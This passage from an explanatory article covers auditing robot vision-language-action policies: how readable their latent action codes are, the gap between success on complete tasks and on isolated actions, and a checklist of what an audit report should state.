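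The codes themselves are less readable than the labelled data might suggest. On tasks it had not trained on, a linear probe identified the type of action from the main code 41.4 per cent of the time, compared with 23.6 per cent for always guessing the most common type. The labels helped to organise the segments, but no loss required each code to match one label. An auditor would learn more from the written steps than from the codes.

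A written step can still misdescribe what the robot can do. Wei and colleagues tested five existing policies on seven complete tasks and on the individual actions within them. Average success was 66 to 96 per cent for complete tasks but only 28 to 39 per cent for isolated actions. A policy that reliably clears a table may therefore be unable to follow "grasp the cup" as a separate instruction.

WALA, CoBoVLA and LexiconVLA report these tests on their own systems, in simulation or on research robots. An independent auditor of a robot in use would have to repeat them where the robot works.

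### What an audit report should state

- **The system tested.** Give the exact weights, codebook, numerical precision and hardware, and explain whether the robot predicts latent actions in use or skips them.
- **The path to the motor commands.** List everything the action decoder reads. If it reads hidden features as well as codes, the log should include them.
- **The evidence for each name.** Give the number and variety of scenes behind it, the result of a test on new scenes, and the share of the robot's latent actions that have no tested name.
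- **Information about real movement.** Report how much the latent actions add to what the robot's state and elapsed time already predict, separately for the arm and the gripper.
- **Replacement tests.** Report separate results for the forward model and the action decoder, and how often the two agree about the movement.
- **The accuracy of previews.** Compare them with what the robot did, and count the failures that they missed.
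- **Checks on motor commands.** State the limits on speed, position and force, which sensors enforce them, and which dangers they can't detect.
- **When to repeat the audit.** A new training run, another precision or a different workplace can each make earlier results unreliable.
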